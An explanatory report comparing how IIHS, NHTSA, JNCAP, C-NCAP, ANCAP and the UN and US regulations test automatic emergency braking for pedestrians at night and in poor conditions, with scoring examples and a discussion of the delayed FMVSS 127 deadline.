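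IIHS began publishing night ratings in 2022, based on tests in less than 1 lux, and they changed the ranking of cars considerably. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 12 vehicles earned only a basic rating or no credit at night, and eight of those had earned one of the top two ratings by day. In a 2022 petition, IIHS describes related tests of nine vehicles on a covered track with no overhead lighting, and argues that braking that works well in the dark would reduce deaths by a larger percentage than deaths and serious injuries combined.

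The institute runs the night tests on both low and high beams, and adjusts the score if the car switches to high beams automatically. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analysed 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023, and found that with high beams the systems responded at night much as they did by day. A driver who turns automatic high beams off may therefore get worse automatic braking at night than the rating suggests.

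The newest results, for cargo vans and large pickups, show that a night test cannot replace a daytime one. IIHS (2026) found that some vehicles did substantially worse on low beams, but several had more trouble with the child dummy by day than with the adult dummy at night. In some runs, the system detected the child dummy at a distance, then lost it as the vehicle came closer. IIHS suspects that the tall bonnet hid the short dummy from the sensors near the rear-view mirror, in which case more light would not have helped.

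### Why the IIHS test with vehicles ahead says little about poor conditions

IIHS's other braking test takes place only in good conditions. The *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025) requires more than 2,000 lux of daylight, a dry road and the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon. Staff do not test in rain, snow, fog or smoke, and nothing else may stand within 3 metres of the car's path.

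The old test ran at 20 and 40 km/h with a dummy car as the target, and represented less than 3% of the rear-end crashes that braking systems might prevent. The current test runs at 50, 60 and 70 km/h and adds a stationary motorcycle and a lorry trailer. IIHS's research suggested that changes of this kind would make the test relevant to 36% of police-reported rear-end crashes and 43% of fatal ones.

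Of the 54 points, 36 are for braking and 18 for warnings. The braking points are split equally between the car and the motorcycle. A vehicle that warns in time in every test and avoids every car, but never brakes for the motorcycle, would score 36 points. It would be rated marginal, since an acceptable rating requires 37 points and a good rating requires 49.

More than 77% of the 2026 models tested earned an acceptable or good rating, according to IIHS. The requirements for the institute's highest award, Top Safety Pick+, include an acceptable rating in this test and a good pedestrian rating. The lower award, Top Safety Pick, requires only an acceptable pedestrian rating (IIHS, October 2026). Both awards therefore depend partly on braking for people in the dark. Neither depends on braking for vehicles in the dark, although the US crash data suggest that AEB prevents fewer rear-end crashes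 at night.

### The US government's pass or fail

The New Car Assessment Program, run by the US government agency NHTSA, started rating pedestrian AEB only with model year 2027. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* of December 2024 added this rating, along with tests of lane keeping and blind spot functions. The changes were to start with model year 2026, but Shepardson (2025) reports that NHTSA postponed them after carmakers asked for a delay, complaining that the agency had not published procedures for a separate set of pedestrian tests.

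The braking tests take place in daylight and darkness, at up to about 60 km/h. A car passes or fails, and the result does not affect its star rating. Buyers therefore cannot tell whether a passing car barely met the criteria or far exceeded them. IIHS's four grades show more of this difference.

Buyers can also confuse pedestrian protection results with pedestrian braking results. In September 2026, NHTSA announced that 102 models from 10 manufacturers had met its new pedestrian protection criteria. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, those tests strike the front of the car with dummy heads and legs to measure how badly it would injure someone. They do not involve the brakes, so a car could pass them and still fail to detect anyone at night. The braking result appears separately, under crash avoidance technology.

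### Oncoming headlamps in Japan and hidden vehicles in China

Japan's programme, JNCAP, has tested braking for pedestrians at night since 2018, at speeds up to 60 km/h. It tests with and without street lamps. In the tests with street lamps, stationary cars face the test car with their headlamps on and the pedestrian crosses from the far side, so the camera must detect a person close to a bright light. No American programme requires this. Euro NCAP has a similar arrangement, but only as a robustness layer that it seldom needs to test on the track. A good Japanese night result is therefore better evidence about headlamp glare than a good American one, although it provides no evidence about low sun.

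China's C-NCAP also tests automatic braking for pedestrians by day and at night. Its 2024 edition added a scenario in which an obstruction hides a vehicle crossing the test car's path. C-NCAP has revised its rules every three years since 2018, so the next edition is due in 2027.

In September 2025, China's industry ministry also published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance. Like UN Regulation 171, it covers systems that steer and control speed together, so its requirements are not directly comparable with the braking tests in the table.

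### ANCAP's version of the European tests

ANCAP, the programme for Australia and New Zealand, uses Euro NCAP's scenarios, scoring and robustness layers. ANCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025) sets the rules for 2026 to 2028. Its adult and child crossing scenarios run at 10 to 60 km/h both by day and at night. As in Europe, manufacturers' field data covers rain, fog, dirt and low sun.

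A car must also meet a minimum for pedestrians before it can earn any points for frontal collisions. By day and at night, it must react to a crossing adult from 10 km/h, and at 20 km/h it must slow down for one walking at only 3 km/h. The minimum rules out a system that does nothing in the dark, but a weak system can still meet it because the speeds are so low.

Small differences remain because ANCAP published its first version in May 2025, before Euro NCAP's latest revision. For example, ANCAP turns a crossing pedestrian's path by 20 degrees either way, while Euro NCAP now uses 10 degrees one way and 20 the other. ANCAP's text also omits the clutter layouts for cyclists, which are to be added later. These differences are too small to matter to a buyer. It matters more whether the car has the same sensors and software in both markets.

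The difference from IIHS is larger. For a pedestrian ahead of the car, for example, ANCAP requires a warning 1.7 seconds before impact, while IIHS requires 2.1 seconds. In the ANCAP test at 60 km/h, the adult walks away at 5 km/h, so the car closes the gap at 15.3 metres per second and must warn the driver by 26 metres. In the IIHS test at about the same speed, the adult is stationary, so the warning must come by 35 metres. A system that recognises the adult at 30 metres on low beams and warns at once would earn credit from ANCAP but not from IIHS.

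### Darkness in UN and US law

UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union and many other countries, tests pedestrian braking only in daylight. In the dark, the system must stay switched on, but no test measures how well it works. The revision due by September 2028 may change this.

Under the heading "robustness", the regulation covers repeatability rather than varied conditions. The laboratory runs each test twice and may run it a third time if the car fails once. The car must pass two runs of each test. Overall, it may fail no more than 10% of its runs with pedestrians and 20% of its runs with cyclists.

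The US standard, FMVSS 127, is much stricter. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires AEB for vehicles and pedestrians on all new light vehicles. In darkness of no more than 0.2 lux, and on low beams as well as high beams, the car must avoid three kinds of pedestrian:

- an adult crossing from the right, at up to 60 km/h
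- an adult standing in the car's path, at up to 55 km/h
- an adult walking away from the car, at up to 65 km/h

By day, a car travelling at up to 50 km/h must also avoid a child dummy that runs out from behind parked cars. The car may not touch the dummy in any run. Regulation 152, by comparison, allows a car travelling at 60 km/h in full daylight to hit the pedestrian dummy at 35 km/h.

The higher figure often mentioned in news reports, 90 mph (145 km/h), is the speed up to which the system must apply the brakes when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent. The equivalent for pedestrians is 45 mph (73 km/h). The car does not have to avoid the collision at those speeds. It must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle ahead at up to 80 km/h by itself and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes.

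### Sensor faults under the two laws

Both laws require a warning light when the system detects that something has blocked a sensor. FMVSS 127 also requires the system to check for such faults continuously, and to warn the driver if it has adjusted itself so that it can no longer meet the standard. A car designed to brake less in fog would therefore have to warn the driver, whereas Euro NCAP allows some loss of performance in its field data without a warning.

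Neither Regulation 152 nor FMVSS 127 includes a standard test with dirt or ice. Regulation 152 has a failure test, but the laboratory simulates an electrical fault, for example by unplugging a component. An unplugged camera is far easier to detect than a dirty one. FMVSS 127 sets out track procedures for vehicles, pedestrians and false braking, but none for blocked sensors. Euro NCAP goes further than either by testing with covered sensors, though its test is simple.

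### When FMVSS 127 will apply

Manufacturers do not yet have to comply with FMVSS 127. The original rule, from May 2024, gave major manufacturers until 1 September 2029. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the hidden-child test but denied most other requests for changes (Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024)). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

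That case is on hold. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the US Department of Transportation told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing an amendment. The amendment NHTSA proposed in November would move the main deadline to September 2031. 林 (2026), in *美擬延後自動緊急煞車強制令兩年 放寬車廠至2031年合規*, reports that small manufacturers and companies that modify vehicles would have until September 2032, and that the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change.

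### One car under three schemes

A car might avoid every pedestrian by day at up to 60 km/h and warn the driver in time at higher speeds. At night, the same car might avoid pedestrians at up to 30 km/h but neither warn nor brake at 40 km/h or more.

Under Regulation 152, the car passes. All the pedestrian tests take place in daylight, so its weakness never comes up.

Under ANCAP's rules, the car loses some of its points for pedestrians. The next table is based on the assumptions that every speed in a grid counts equally and that the manufacturer predicts the failures honestly. Half of the tests in each grid are at night. In the crossing scenarios, the car fails at three of the six night speeds. When the adult walks ahead of the car, it fails in seven of the ten night rows, because those rows include four for warnings at 50 to 80 km/h.

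| Part of the score | Calculation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, standard range | 3 of 12 rows × 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Walking ahead, standard range | 7 of 20 rows × 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Crossing, extended range | 75% of the credit, which pays 75% of 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Walking ahead, extended range | 65% of the credit, which pays 50% of 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Total | | 1.95 |

The car therefore loses about 2 of the 60 points for frontal collisions and could still get a very good rating, although it would hit most of the pedestrians it met on an ordinary city street at night without slowing down. If the manufacturer instead claimed without evidence that the car avoids everyone at night, the laboratory would probably find out. It runs three random night tests in each scenario, and in the crossing scenarios there is about a one in eight chance that all three use speeds at which the car succeeds. If the laboratory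 found that the claim was false, the manufacturer could lose the whole score for the scenario.

The same car does badly in the IIHS pedestrian test. It avoids the child at both speeds because that test takes place by day. In the dark, it avoids the crossing adult at 12 mph but hits the crossing adult at 25 mph and the standing adult at both 25 and 37 mph. With three failures in the four dark tests, it would probably miss both IIHS awards. If it performed as well on high beams as it does by day, it would regain some points.

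The three results are all valid because the tests weight daylight and darkness differently. Regulation 152 checks that the car meets a daytime minimum, ANCAP spreads its points over 21 scenarios that mostly take place by day, and IIHS bases most of its pedestrian rating on performance in the dark. The IIHS rating is therefore more relevant to a buyer who often drives on unlit roads. Once FMVSS 127 applies, it would not allow the car to be sold as it is.

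### Whether the law should test robustness

Carmakers object to FMVSS 127 mainly because they say current technology cannot meet it, and NHTSA now partly agrees. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison as saying that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". Safety groups disagree. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, calls the deadline extension unnecessary and finds it confusing that the same government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

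The test results support a position between the two. The American Automobile Association's night-time results improved sharply between 2019 and 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025), but those cars travelled at 25 mph (40 km/h), and the braking distance at 60 km/h is more than twice as long. At least one vehicle earned a good rating in each IIHS test of vans and pickups, so even heavy vehicles can do well. However, a vehicle can earn that rating without a perfect result in every run, which FMVSS 127 requires.

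NHTSA could have split the deadline, requiring cars to avoid pedestrians at night at up to 40 km/h from 2029 and at higher speeds from 2031. Many cars already meet the lower requirement or come close, and the split would have removed the weakest systems from the market two years earlier.

Carmakers have a stronger case against having to pass every run. If a car avoids the dummy in 95% of runs, it has only a 36% chance of passing 20 different tests with one run each (0.95²⁰). Manufacturers must therefore design for a much higher success rate than the test speeds alone would require. Under Regulation 152's rule of two successes in up to three runs, the same car would have a 99.3% chance of passing each test and about an 86% chance of passing all 20, leaving aside the 10% limit. NHTSA could allow one repeat without lowering any speed. A repeat would not help a pedestrian hit on the first run,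 however, so the allowance should cover chance variation between runs and not a speed at which the car regularly fails.

Cost is a weaker objection. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would cost about $354 million and prevent at least 360 deaths and 24,000 injuries each year. That is less than $1 million for each death prevented, even without counting the injuries. The cost estimate would be too low if many cars needed new sensors instead of new software. But better headlamps and automatic high beams would also help, and they benefit the driver. There may be costs after the sale too. 林 reports that the US tyre industry association is concerned that custom wheels and tyres could interfere with driver assistance systems.

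Stricter requirements can also lead to more false braking. FMVSS 127 partly addresses this by requiring that a car not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate in the road or between two parked cars. Both tests are run with nobody near the road, so a car that brakes for people waiting at the kerb could still pass. A law that tests cars in clutter or darkness should include a person waiting at the kerb.

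Consumer advocates reply that differences between cars will persist without a law. Consumer Reports' *Big win for safer roads as U.S. sets new rule* points out that not all systems detect pedestrians reliably or work well in the dark. Buyers of cheap cars, and the pedestrians those cars might hit, have little influence on manufacturers that ignore ratings.

The case for regulation is strongest for darkness and obstruction, because laboratories can measure light in lux and the position of a parked car in centimetres, and several programmes have used such tests for years. Clutter is less suitable for regulation, because laws change slowly and manufacturers would have years to tune their systems to a fixed set of bins and posts. Tests in rain and fog are not ready to become law. Two laboratories with the same setting produce different amounts of artificial rain, so a regulator cannot fairly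 ban a car for failing in it. For these conditions, the law could require carmakers to show how they tested the system and to ensure that it warns the driver when it cannot perceive the road, and authorities could check cars already in use.

Ratings can help regulators decide when a test is ready to become a legal requirement, because a manufacturer that fails a rating test loses points but can still sell the car. In the United States, NHTSA instead set its legal requirement for pedestrian braking in darkness in 2024, before its rating programme covered pedestrian braking. The disappointing results of the preliminary rating tests then became a reason to delay the law.
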